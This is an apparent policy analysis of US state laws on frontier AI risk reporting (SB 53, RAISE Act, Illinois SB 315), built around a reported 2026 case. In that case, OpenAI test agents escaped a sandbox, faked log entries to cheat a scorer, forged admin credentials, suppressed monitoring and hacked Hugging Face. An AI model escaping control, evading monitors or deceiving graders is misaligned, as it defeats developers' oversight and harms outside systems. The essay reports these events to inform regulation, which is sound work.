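# Whether frontier AI labs should be required to report specific catastrophic risks

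## What labs must report now, and when

A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Lawmakers worry that such a model could help someone make a biological weapon, or could itself carry out a cyberattack unsupervised or escape its developer's control. In response, California passed a law in 2025, and New York and Illinois followed with laws that take effect on January 1, 2027. All three states require the largest developers to assess catastrophic risk, publish or file summaries of their conclusions, and report certain incidents to the state.

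None of the three states generally requires a developer to report a specific danger it finds in a model. A company that discovers its model can guide a novice through dangerous laboratory work may not have to report this if nobody has been harmed. Some critics want a new legal duty to report such findings. Others prefer the present system of broad assessments, and still others think reporting is too weak and want the law to make the company act. Judging between these positions requires fairly exact knowledge of the existing rules, starting with California's, since the other two states borrow most of their wording.

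California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, created the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. He had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, the year before he signed SB 53.

### Whom the law covers, and what counts as a catastrophe

SB 53 applies to a "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. A frontier model is a foundation model (one with broad training data, general output and many possible uses) trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. That total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the act's duties apply only to large developers. Smaller ones must publish some basic facts about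 each new model, report incidents and not make false statements, but the act's civil penalties apply only to large developers.

"Catastrophic risk" has a long definition, and each part of it excludes something. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident, and in that incident the model must be doing one of three things:

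- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Legislators left out risks from information that is already public in a similar form, from lawful federal government activity, and from combinations with other software in which the model made no material difference. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The definition also leaves out some harms large enough to meet its numerical thresholds. A billion-dollar hack seems to fall outside the cyberattack item if a criminal closely directs the model, because a human is supervising. Harm that builds up across thousands of small frauds does not count because it does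 not come from a single incident.

The duty to report events to the state turns on another term, "critical safety incident". Four kinds of event qualify:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numerical parameters that make the model what it is), or their modification or theft, if death or bodily injury results;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
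- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these four items, deception by a model, can occur before anyone is hurt, and it also excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. That exclusion is sensible, since testers provoke such behaviour on purpose and would otherwise have to file a report after every successful test. But the definition still leaves out most near misses, such as a model that is able to design a pathogen but has deceived nobody. The four items also determine whether an event such as the 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had to be reported to the state.

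### The four filings

A large developer must first write a frontier AI framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework describes how the company approaches ten matters, including the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside assessors, its security for unreleased model weights and its handling of risks from its internal use of its own models. The duty depends on the company's size and computing power, not on any discovery about a model, and no discovery in itself obliges the company to change the framework. The company must review the framework at least once a year, update it "as appropriate", and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

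How detailed a framework must be remains unsettled. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, lists this among the choices California faces in implementing the law. The level of detail matters because a company must follow the framework it writes. If it promises to repeat biological tests every six months, or to withdraw any model that crosses a stated threshold, and then breaks that promise, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. In that sense California already has duties to update and to act, but each company chooses its own and can change them if it publishes the change and its reasons.

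The transparency report is public too, subject to redactions for trade secrets and security. A developer must publish it before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Deploying a model means making it available to third parties, except when access is mainly for development or evaluation. A model that stays inside the company therefore needs no transparency report, however capable it is. Every frontier developer must list the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses and general restrictions, along with a website and a means of contact. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, how much outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework.

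The act does not define "results". It does not list the findings a summary must contain, set a level of detail or require companies to name the worst thing the testers saw. One company might write that it tested the model for biological risk, found it below the relevant threshold and released it with standard safeguards. Another might describe the laboratory step the model helped with, how often it succeeded and which safeguard failed to stop it. Both have summarized results, but the first has given a general assessment, while the second has in effect published a specific-risk report, an account of one identified danger with the path to harm and the evidence. Before the final vote, legislative staff wrote in the floor analysis for Assembly members, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". The act encourages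 developers to match or exceed industry best practice but expressly does not require it.

A third, confidential filing covers internal use. A large developer must send the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models. The summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies in writing. SB 53 again sets no minimum content. Cal OES must restrict access to staff who need to know, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. The sentence that creates the duty ends "with written updates, as appropriate", which could refer to updates to the risk summary or only to changes in the schedule. On the first reading, this is the closest SB 53 comes to requiring developers to update an assessment, though "as appropriate" leaves the timing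 largely to the company.

The incident report also goes to Cal OES in confidence. Any frontier developer, large or not, must file one within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident. Cal OES must provide a way to report the incident's date, why it qualifies, a short plain description and whether it involved internal use. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours. The developer may amend its incident report when it learns more. Cal OES and the Attorney General can pass reports on to the Governor, the Legislature, other state agencies and the federal government. From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must also send the Governor and Legislature a yearly report with anonymized totals.

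Cal OES invites reports of critical safety incidents and periodic internal-use summaries on its page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. It offers no separate channel for a danger that a company has found but that has not yet hurt anyone. The developer's size, a deployment, a scheduled date and an incident each trigger one of the four filings, but discovering a danger does not trigger any of them.

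### A danger found two months after release

In a hypothetical case, a large developer releases a model on March 2. Its transparency report, published the same day, summarizes tests in which the model gave no significant help with biological weapons. On May 4, the company's testers prompt the model in a new way and find that it reliably solves a laboratory problem that had stopped amateurs from producing a dangerous virus. No one outside the company has discovered this, and nobody has been harmed.

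No one has been injured and the model has not deceived anyone, so there is no critical safety incident and the 15-day clock does not start. The 24-hour rule does not apply either, however alarming the finding, because it covers incidents that pose an imminent risk, and the company has found a risk without an incident. The company does not have to publish a new transparency report now because it has deployed nothing new. If it releases a successor in September, it must publish a report on that model then.

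The next internal-use summary might be due on June 30. It would include the May finding only if the company had assessed it as a risk from its own internal use, but the obvious danger here comes from customers. Even then, Cal OES would learn of the finding eight weeks after the discovery, and the public would not learn of it at all. The yearly review of the framework covers the company's methods and need not mention a particular model's behaviour. So unless the company has promised more in its framework, it can lawfully file nothing in May and quite possibly never report this danger.

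Three separate duties could change that outcome, and people who argue about the gap often conflate them. A duty to disclose would require the company to tell Cal OES or the public that it had found this capability in this model. A duty to update would require it to revise the March assessment, which is still on its website and which it now knows is wrong. A duty to act would require it to reduce the danger by blocking the relevant requests, restricting access or withdrawing the model.

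Meeting one duty would not guarantee that the company met the others. It might block the requests within an hour and tell no one. It might send Cal OES a complete account and go on selling the model unchanged. Or it might revise its public assessment to say that biological risk is somewhat higher, without identifying the capability that prompted the change. The duties also require different things of the state. An office needs little expertise to receive a disclosure, but somebody has to judge whether a revised assessment is adequate, and a duty to act needs a standard for how much risk is too much.

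### False statements and employees who speak up

Two provisions of SB 53 partly close the gap. The first bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or about how they manage that risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about compliance with their own frameworks. It does not apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

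In the invented case, the March report was honest when the company published it, so the good-faith exception should protect it. But if an executive tells customers in June, after the May 4 change, that the model gives no significant help with biological weapons, that is a false statement about catastrophic risk, and the company faces a penalty of up to $1 million. It is less clear whether the company can leave the March report online without comment. The act bans making false statements but does not expressly require a company to correct a statement that has gone out of date, so keeping quiet is safer than offering reassurance.

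If the testers had found the same thing in February, the ban would have prohibited the company from reporting in March that it found nothing significant. A summary vague enough to omit the finding might also be misleading, though the act does not define the word. The ban therefore strengthens the transparency report much more at release than in the months afterwards.

The second provision bars a frontier developer from using a contract or policy to stop a "covered employee" from disclosing certain information, and from retaliating against one who does. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information shows either a violation of the act or a catastrophic risk from the company's work that amounts to "a specific and substantial danger" to people's health or safety. Protecting disclosures of such a danger is the closest SB 53 comes to a specific-risk report, but the provision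 leaves the decision to the employee and does not require the company to report.

In May, then, one of the testers could take the virus finding to the Attorney General even though the company had broken no rule. She could also take it to a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with power to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include the press or Cal OES, which receives the company's own filings. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on any investigation. They must share the disclosures at least quarterly with officers and directors, except those whom a disclosure accuses. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that protected activity contributed to the company's action, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action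 anyway.

The main weakness of the whistleblower protections is that they cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That includes a safety tester but probably not an engineer on another team who overhears the test result, though California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report violations of law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. On the business side, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet objected in a joint letter, reprinted in the floor analysis, that the test of a specific and substantial danger is inherently subjective, particularly in research, where experts may disagree about which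 actions constitute risk.

Employees matter more because the state has few other ways to find out whether a lab is complying. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), points out that the act provides no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement would have to rest on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. ARI was arguing against the law as a national model, but its description fits the act's text. No one outside a company routinely checks whether its summary matches its test results.

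### What the amendments of September 2025 took out

Earlier drafts of SB 53 went further. In July 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described a version that would have required developers to conduct and publish risk assessments for models they used only internally, which no major developer then did. It would also have required them to report unauthorized access to their model weights even if no one was hurt.

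Legislators removed both features on September 5, 2025, a little over three weeks before the Governor signed the bill. The California Legislature's floor analysis lists the changes. Legislators limited some categories of critical safety incident to those that result in harm, so a lab doesn't have to report the theft of a model's weights until it leads to injury or death. They replaced public disclosure of internal-use assessments with confidential summaries to Cal OES. They also merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk.

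Other amendments reduced the pressure on companies to file accurately. Legislators dropped independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, added the good-faith exception to the ban on false statements, and removed contractors from whistleblower protection.

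The whistleblower chapter keeps part of the older incident definition and still counts unauthorized access to model weights as a critical safety incident if it leads to injury or property loss. The company's own duty to report covers such access only if it leads to injury. An employee's job may therefore include managing the risk of an event that the employer would not have to report.

Anthropic supported the narrowed bill, telling legislators that the bill would formalize practices many frontier companies already followed. It also praised the bill for relying on disclosure rather than prescriptive technical mandates. The three business groups remained opposed unless the Legislature amended the bill further. They thought quarterly summaries were unnecessary and the 15-day deadline was too rigid, because a company may not know all the facts by then. Their objection to the deadline has some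 merit, although a developer can file a short first report and amend it.

On November 18, 2026, Governor Newsom's office released recommendations from the state's expert advisers for stricter AI safety rules (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the group proposes wider incident reporting, baseline standards set by the state, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and power for the state to order an emergency shutdown. These proposals do not change what developers must file today.

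### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on March 27, 2026, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The operative text is in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Illinois followed on July 6, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Both states use California's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident almost word for word.

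| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Incident report | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from facts supporting a reasonable belief |
| Imminent risk to life from an incident | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
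| Internal-use summaries | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or another schedule the state office agrees to | Every three months, or another schedule, with agency agreement |
| Independent audit | None required | None required | Yearly |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

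The shorter deadlines would make no difference to the company with the virus finding. The 72-hour deadline, like the 15-day one, runs from a critical safety incident, and none had occurred by May 4. Both newer laws also require developers to file a disclosure statement and renew it on any "material change", but its listed contents are the company's names, addresses, owners and contact persons, so a new weapons capability does not require the company to refile, though a new office address can.

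Illinois goes furthest on verification. It is the first state to require yearly independent audits of frontier developers, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The auditor gets access to unredacted materials and reports on whether the company has substantially complied with the rules on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. The company must then publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The act does not ask the auditor to judge whether a model is dangerous, though an auditor might well notice that a published summary left out an awkward result. In California, SB 813 and AB 1405, signed in September 2026, set up a register and a credential for AI auditors, but Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that developers need not hire one.

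Congress could still override much of this. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, would have barred states from imposing new risk transparency, audit and incident reporting obligations on AI developers. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that one of the bill's two sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, released an outline on November 19 under which more protective state laws would survive. The bill is pending.

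New York has the clearest route to a broader reporting duty without a new statute. The office within the Department of Financial Services that administers the RAISE Act can make rules to implement it and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would serve safety and transparency. Under SB 53, by contrast, Cal OES can make rules only to recognize equivalent federal incident-reporting standards. It is debatable whether New York's power covers reports of dangers that have not yet caused harm, but the wording does not limit it to incidents.

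## The Hugging Face breach as a test of the law

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. The models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face with no human directing them. In the opening findings of SB 53, the California Legislature lists AI-enabled hacking and loss of control among the catastrophic risks behind the act. Yet OpenAI may have had no duty to report the breach to the state.

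### What happened, and who noticed

The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must exploit a given flaw in software. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. It had confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and a smaller share came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use.

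OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, to study the models' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents, each meant to work alone on its own task, found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents were trying to cheat on the test. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of their actions between July 9 and 13, and said they had opened no customer content except five datasets apparently linked to hacking benchmarks.

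The dates below come mostly from the technical report that OpenAI published on August 26.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training runs leave one another messages and reach the internet without permission | An OpenAI team sees some of this; the leaders who later handle the July 5 incident do not grasp its significance |
| June 27 | An alert flags unusual network activity | OpenAI responders trace it to ExploitGym; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
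| July 5 | A second alert follows an outage | OpenAI finds an administrator-level compromise of an internal service, takes it offline and resumes testing on July 7 |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again | OpenAI does not yet notice |
| July 11–13 | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects and stops them |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack | OpenAI asks the next day, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
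| July 19–20 | An alert flags other activity inside OpenAI's network | OpenAI investigates and connects its models to the attack |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role | |

Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI when OpenAI made the connection, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### Three categories that require serious harm

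Unauthorized access to model weights, the first of the four categories of critical safety incident, counts only if it leads to death or injury. The breach injured nobody, so it doesn't fall into this category, whatever files the agents reached.

The breach comes closer to the second category, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The models carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, both of which are on the act's list of catastrophic conduct. But the harm fell far below the act's thresholds. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), which applies the state laws to this case, reports that the breach involved no physical injury and limited monetary harm.

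The breach doesn't fall under the third category, loss of control, for the same reason it doesn't fall under the first. OpenAI plainly lost control of its models for several days, but nobody was hurt.

### Whether the models deceived their developer

The fourth category, deception of the developer, does not require an injury. It has three elements: deceptive techniques that subvert controls or monitoring, a setting other than an evaluation designed to elicit them, and materially increased catastrophic risk. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the breach might satisfy any one of these elements but doubted that it satisfied all three. Some of the evidence they lacked has since become public.

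They were unsure about deception because the agents might simply have used every available means to solve the task, and nobody had yet said whether the agents tried to hide what they did. METR later found that they had tried to. The agents researched ways to alter the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts METR reviewed contained faked entries, all of them small trials. In the reasoning METR read, however, the agents always aimed to fool the program that scored the test and never a human.

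The breach probably satisfies this element. OpenAI could argue that cheating an automated scorer is different from deceiving the company, but that argument seems weak because the company relies on scores and transcripts to know what its models did. OpenAI also reported that agents had forged administrator credentials for one of its internal systems, which is a fairly clear case of using deception to get past a control.

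Press accounts have overstated the scope of the act's exception for evaluations. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the act expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, and the San Francisco news site Mission Local described reportable incidents as ones that happen outside an evaluation. But the act excludes only "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", where the behaviour is deceiving the developer to subvert its controls. ExploitGym measures whether a model can exploit flaws in target software. Its instructions told agents to use one specified flaw and warned that they would fail if they used anything else, so it was hardly designed to make them deceive OpenAI.

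Arnold and Llerena also think the exception arguably does not apply, and its wording supports them. It could not cover the first episodes in May, which happened in training runs. The exception would fit a different case that KQED describes, in which a researcher dared an early version of Mythos, an Anthropic model, to escape from an isolated system, and it did.

The last element, materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to satisfy. Arnold and Llerena point out that most improvements in a model's capability make the possible consequences of its actions more serious, and that a breach with no injuries is far from mass casualties. But OpenAI itself called the breach a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and wrote that the capabilities of today's models make loss-of-control incidents possible. In the breach, models did two of the things that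 the act associates with catastrophe, without being prompted to. The breach did not show how those actions would lead to 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage, and the act gives no baseline for judging an increase in risk. A company could reasonably decide either way on whether the breach met this element.

OpenAI would also have to decide quickly whether it had to report. If it discovered the incident on July 20, the 15-day deadline fell on August 4, three weeks before METR published its evidence about altered records. Arnold and Llerena object that a company must establish both that its model deceived someone and that the model has become more dangerous before it has to report, even though officials need incident reports to find out whether either is true.

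### The state's reading

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told an Assembly hearing on August 10 that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. The agency's spokesperson told the same outlet that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

That point is reasonable for ordinary incidents, such as the theft of a lab's payroll records, which reveal little about the lab's models, but it is weak when the models themselves are the attackers. Snow's conclusion is still defensible because of the last element, though he spoke 16 days before METR's report appeared. His view also does not bind the courts or the Attorney General, who enforces the act.

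Outsiders cannot easily check whether OpenAI filed a report anyway, because such reports are confidential. KQED reported that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. The agency's interpretation also excludes the breach from its first yearly report to the Legislature.

Other companies' cases raise the same problem. Anthropic has disclosed that Claude models broke into three companies' systems while being tested for cybersecurity skills, CNA reported in September. CNA also found no broad US requirement to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. Meta has also disclosed unauthorized access to outside systems, and Mission Local reported that SB 53 did not cover any of these incidents.

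A later OpenAI finding seems to fit the deception category better. In early October the company reported that agents deployed internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Someone would still have to decide whether the agents had used deception and whether catastrophic risk had materially increased.

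### What a duty to report the danger would have changed

Suppose California had required developers to report a specific danger when they found it, whether or not it had hurt anyone. OpenAI had two main chances to make such a report before the attack.

The first came in late May, when one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. If a 15-day deadline had run from May 26, a report would have been due on June 10, a month before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But the finding might not have looked like a catastrophic risk at the time, since some of these agents were only looking for a missing file. The people who ran the incident response in July did not learn of its significance either. A reporting duty would have helped only if it covered models getting around their controls and the company had a way to pass such findings to the people who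 file the reports.

The case for a report was much stronger on July 5. Responders found the administrator-level compromise that day, and they already knew from the June alert that agents in ExploitGym had been misusing the same service. Arnold and Llerena would base reporting on information that is unexpected, indicates advanced capabilities in a high-risk field such as hacking, or demonstrates a failure of safety or security. The July 5 finding seems to meet all three criteria.

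The deadline would then have determined whether the report was due before the breach. Under a 15-day limit, the report could have arrived as late as July 20, a week after the attack ended. Under New York's 72-hour limit, it would have been due on July 8, three days before the agents compromised Hugging Face. CalMatters reported that the Governor's expert advisers now recommend a 48-hour limit for critical safety incidents, which would have made the report due on July 7, the day testing resumed.

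Even a prompt report might not have prevented the breach, because Cal OES has no power under SB 53 to halt a test. An official might have asked whether anything similar had happened before, which is one of the questions Arnold and Llerena think reports should answer. A thorough reply would have included what happened in May. The state could also have warned other companies, if the law allowed it to share what it learned. A duty to update would have required OpenAI to revise any assessment that assumed the sandbox would hold. Only a duty to act could have required it to keep the tests off after July 5 until it understood what its agents were doing.

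### What voluntary disclosure left out

OpenAI gave the public far more information than the short, confidential incident report under SB 53 would have given the state. On August 26, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood published a 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). People who argue that labs already disclose serious problems voluntarily can cite these publications.

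But OpenAI was not free to choose when to disclose the breach. Hugging Face had gone public five days earlier, and in the week of OpenAI's first statement, people in the industry were demanding more detail. OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no timeline, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The breach is therefore weak evidence of what a lab does when no outside victim has noticed anything.

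OpenAI also set the limits of the outside investigation. It chose an 18-day window, June 26 to July 13, which left out irregular activity from May that it had acknowledged. By agreement, METR did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security compromise extended, or how well the company investigated and responded. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but METR wrote that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted in its report.

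METR's staff also acknowledged worrying that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They said this worry affected some judgment calls in drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

The investigation is good evidence of how the agents behaved during the attack, but it cannot show whether OpenAI responded properly to the earlier signs. A legal duty to report or act would have governed that response, and the public knows about it mainly from OpenAI's own account, in which the company admits that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that what OpenAI knew, and when, remains an open question.

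### The Attorney General's case

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). On November 16 he sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court, alleging that it failed to secure and monitor its testing, missed or ignored signs that its agents were escaping, and misled the public about its safety practices.

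The complaint alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents by the time of the suit but had told investigators of more than 80, according to International Business Times UK. If that is right, about two-thirds of the incidents OpenAI had counted were still not public four months after the breach. The larger number counts incidents, not successful attacks, and doesn't show how many were serious enough for a sensible reporting law to cover. Even so, it came from a state investigation rather than voluntary disclosure, and Bonta's office says OpenAI still has not answered its detailed questions.

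The complaint also describes an episode on September 20, after OpenAI had tightened its security, in which an agent allegedly escaped its sandbox during a training run and used an outside chatbot. According to the complaint, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. In August, the company had written that it expected responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. It is unclear whether this alert was in that class.

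OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major lab has identified, and that OpenAI has made an extensive and transparent effort to address the problem. OpenAI has also called for California to strengthen SB 53.

Bonta makes two claims, one for public nuisance and one under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He is seeking $2,500 for each violation of that law, compared with a maximum of $1 million under SB 53. The court orders he wants could matter more than the money. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* lists injunctions and the surrender of profits among the remedies. An injunction could require OpenAI to change how it tests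 its models. A judge would then, in effect, be imposing a duty to act on one company after the harm had occurred. No court has yet ruled on either claim.

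## The case for general assessments

Some industry groups and AI safety researchers would rather rely on general assessments, in which a developer gives an overall account of its catastrophic risks, than require companies to report each serious danger as they find it. They hold this view even after the Hugging Face breach, which may make such a requirement seem the obvious remedy. The industry groups want light duties that let the company decide most of the content, while the researchers, mainly at Redwood Research and METR, want reports far fuller than any state law requires. Both positions rely on the idea that people judge a company's risk better as a whole than one danger at a time.

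### Trust but verify

California's approach comes largely from a group of experts that Governor Newsom convened after he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls the approach "trust but verify". It argues that the state should draw on developers' own accounts of their models, because developers know the technology best, and that outside evaluators, independent researchers and whistleblowers should be able to check those accounts.

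The group asked for more openness about broad topics, including how companies manage risk, protect model weights and test models before release. It also wanted the public to know how much access outside evaluators get, whether the developer pays them and whether they can speak freely. Bommasani and colleagues described the science of evaluating AI as immature, which is a good reason not to write particular tests into law.

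Supporters of general assessments also expected publicity to change behaviour. If developers publish their practices and outsiders verify them, a careless company stands out, and the others have a reason to compete on safety. Anthropic made a related argument in its 2025 letter, which the California Legislature reprinted in its floor analysis. The company preferred disclosure to technical mandates, and warned that without a law, labs could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programs in order to compete. A law that mostly formalized Anthropic's existing practices would require little change from Anthropic, but its worry about less careful rivals is still reasonable.

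John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, restated the case in October in the institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). He calls compulsory disclosure "the right starting point", because detailed rules cannot keep pace with AI. A law that named one biology test might be out of date before it took effect, but a company that must publish and follow its own methods can improve them as its models improve.

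This is a good argument against prescribing tests or safeguards, but a much weaker one against a duty to report dangers. For example, a law could require a company to notify the state if it finds that its model can guide a novice through making a virus. Legislators would not need to rewrite that rule whenever the tests changed, because it would not depend on which test revealed the problem.

Bailey's phrase "starting point" also suggests that more requirements could follow. Ziosi, Singer and their co-writers at the Carnegie Endowment likewise call SB 53 a first step. They think governments face an "evidence dilemma" because acting early may lock in rules that don't work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. Disclosures under SB 53 should ease the dilemma by giving lawmakers evidence for later policies. But a summary that leaves out the most worrying test result provides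 little of that evidence.

Other writers at free-market institutes want to spread the burden or keep it small. *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* (Howell, 2026) argues that managing risk in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing it in frontier models, and that developers can't and shouldn't do both alone. The damage from a model that hacks well does depend partly on how fast hospitals and banks fix their software, but they could prepare better if somebody told them what the model can do. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls for light-touch federal rules that address core concerns without sacrificing innovation.

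California has done more to trust developers than to verify their claims. Bommasani and colleagues warned that transparency often fails to produce accountability without separate checks, and that developers alone cannot fully understand their models' risks. Legislators then dropped independent audits from SB 53. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the breach, said in a personal capacity that more audits might not help much yet. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that companies' claims about loss of control are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly.

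The working group's own account of the oil industry raises a further doubt about letting a company choose what goes into its assessment. Researchers at ExxonMobil modelled future warming fairly accurately while the company publicly called such projections uncertain or speculative. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that outsiders need to assess risks independently. The example also suggests that a company free to choose what it reports may leave out the findings the public most needs.

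### Cost, hypothetical risks and deadlines

The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, opposed even SB 53's modest duties. It complained that developers would spend significant time and money on "hypothetical risks rather than addressing actual, demonstrable harms", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety*. The working group, by contrast, had wanted policymakers to consider predictions, simulations and adversarial tests as well as evidence of harms that have already happened.

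The objection that these risks are speculative has become less convincing, at least for hacking. Ziosi, Singer and colleagues note that models have since found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. The objection also applies more to general assessments than to reports on specific risks, because a broad forecast of catastrophic risk involves more speculation. If a tester watches a model solve a dangerous laboratory problem, the company has observed what the model can do, even if nobody has yet misused it.

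Bommasani and colleagues respond to the objection about cost by arguing that companies already produce much of the relevant information for their own use, so sharing it is considerably cheaper than creating it. The state can reduce the burden further with a good reporting system, fewer duplicate filings and a focus on information that officials can act on. A short account of a test result meets those conditions at least as well as a broad assessment, which someone has to write from many sources.

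The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet also criticized the penalties in their joint letter. They thought a $1 million fine was excessive for what might be a paperwork error, although $1 million is the maximum. They asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation and for enforcement to focus on material failures. Legislators could grant all of this and still require companies to report dangers. However, it would be odd to give a company 60 days to correct a failure to report an urgent danger.

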